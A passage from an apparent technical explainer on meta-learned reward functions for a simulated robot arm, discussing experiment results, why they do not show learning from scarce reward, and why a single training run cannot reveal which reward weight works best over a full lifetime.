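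The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. Each learner had only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, and updated its policy after every four episodes. Learners succeeded much more often with the learned reward than with a hand-designed dense reward, and made little or no progress with only the sparse success signal. The learned reward also worked for new positions of the door or button, but did much worse on new kinds of task.

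These results do not show that the method can learn from a scarce true reward. The reward network received only sparse success signals as input, but the outer objective used the dense reward while the network was being trained, and the sparse test came afterwards. The horizon was also very short when measured in policy updates, with only two rounds per lifetime. The researchers leave a comparison with ES or meta-gradients to future work.

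### What a single run allows

All these methods need more than one run. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) distinguishes methods that improve an agent during its only lifetime from those that need many lifetimes. ES belongs to the second group, and Vicol and colleagues likewise classify PES as unable to work within a single run. PES can change w before a run ends, but it needs several perturbed copies running in parallel.

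The robot arm's policy is easy to copy because it is a file. Two copies could take turns on the same arm, though this would require twice the practice. This is harder when a run permanently changes its surroundings or is limited to only 50,000 episodes.

The designer could then try different weights one after the other. In the tossing example, suppose an untrained arm practises for five updates at w = 0.6 and then five at w = 0.4. Its success rate rises by 0.0059 at w = 0.6 and by 0.0091 at w = 0.4. In the opposite order, it rises by 0.0079 at w = 0.4 and then by 0.0071 at w = 0.6. The lower weight looks better in both orders, although the higher one is better over 100 updates.

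Longer windows would not solve this, because the second window always starts from a policy that the first has changed. A single run can show how the arm responds to a weight over the next few updates, but not how it would have ended up with a different weight from the start. That information has to come from a simulator, earlier runs or a model of how the arm learns.
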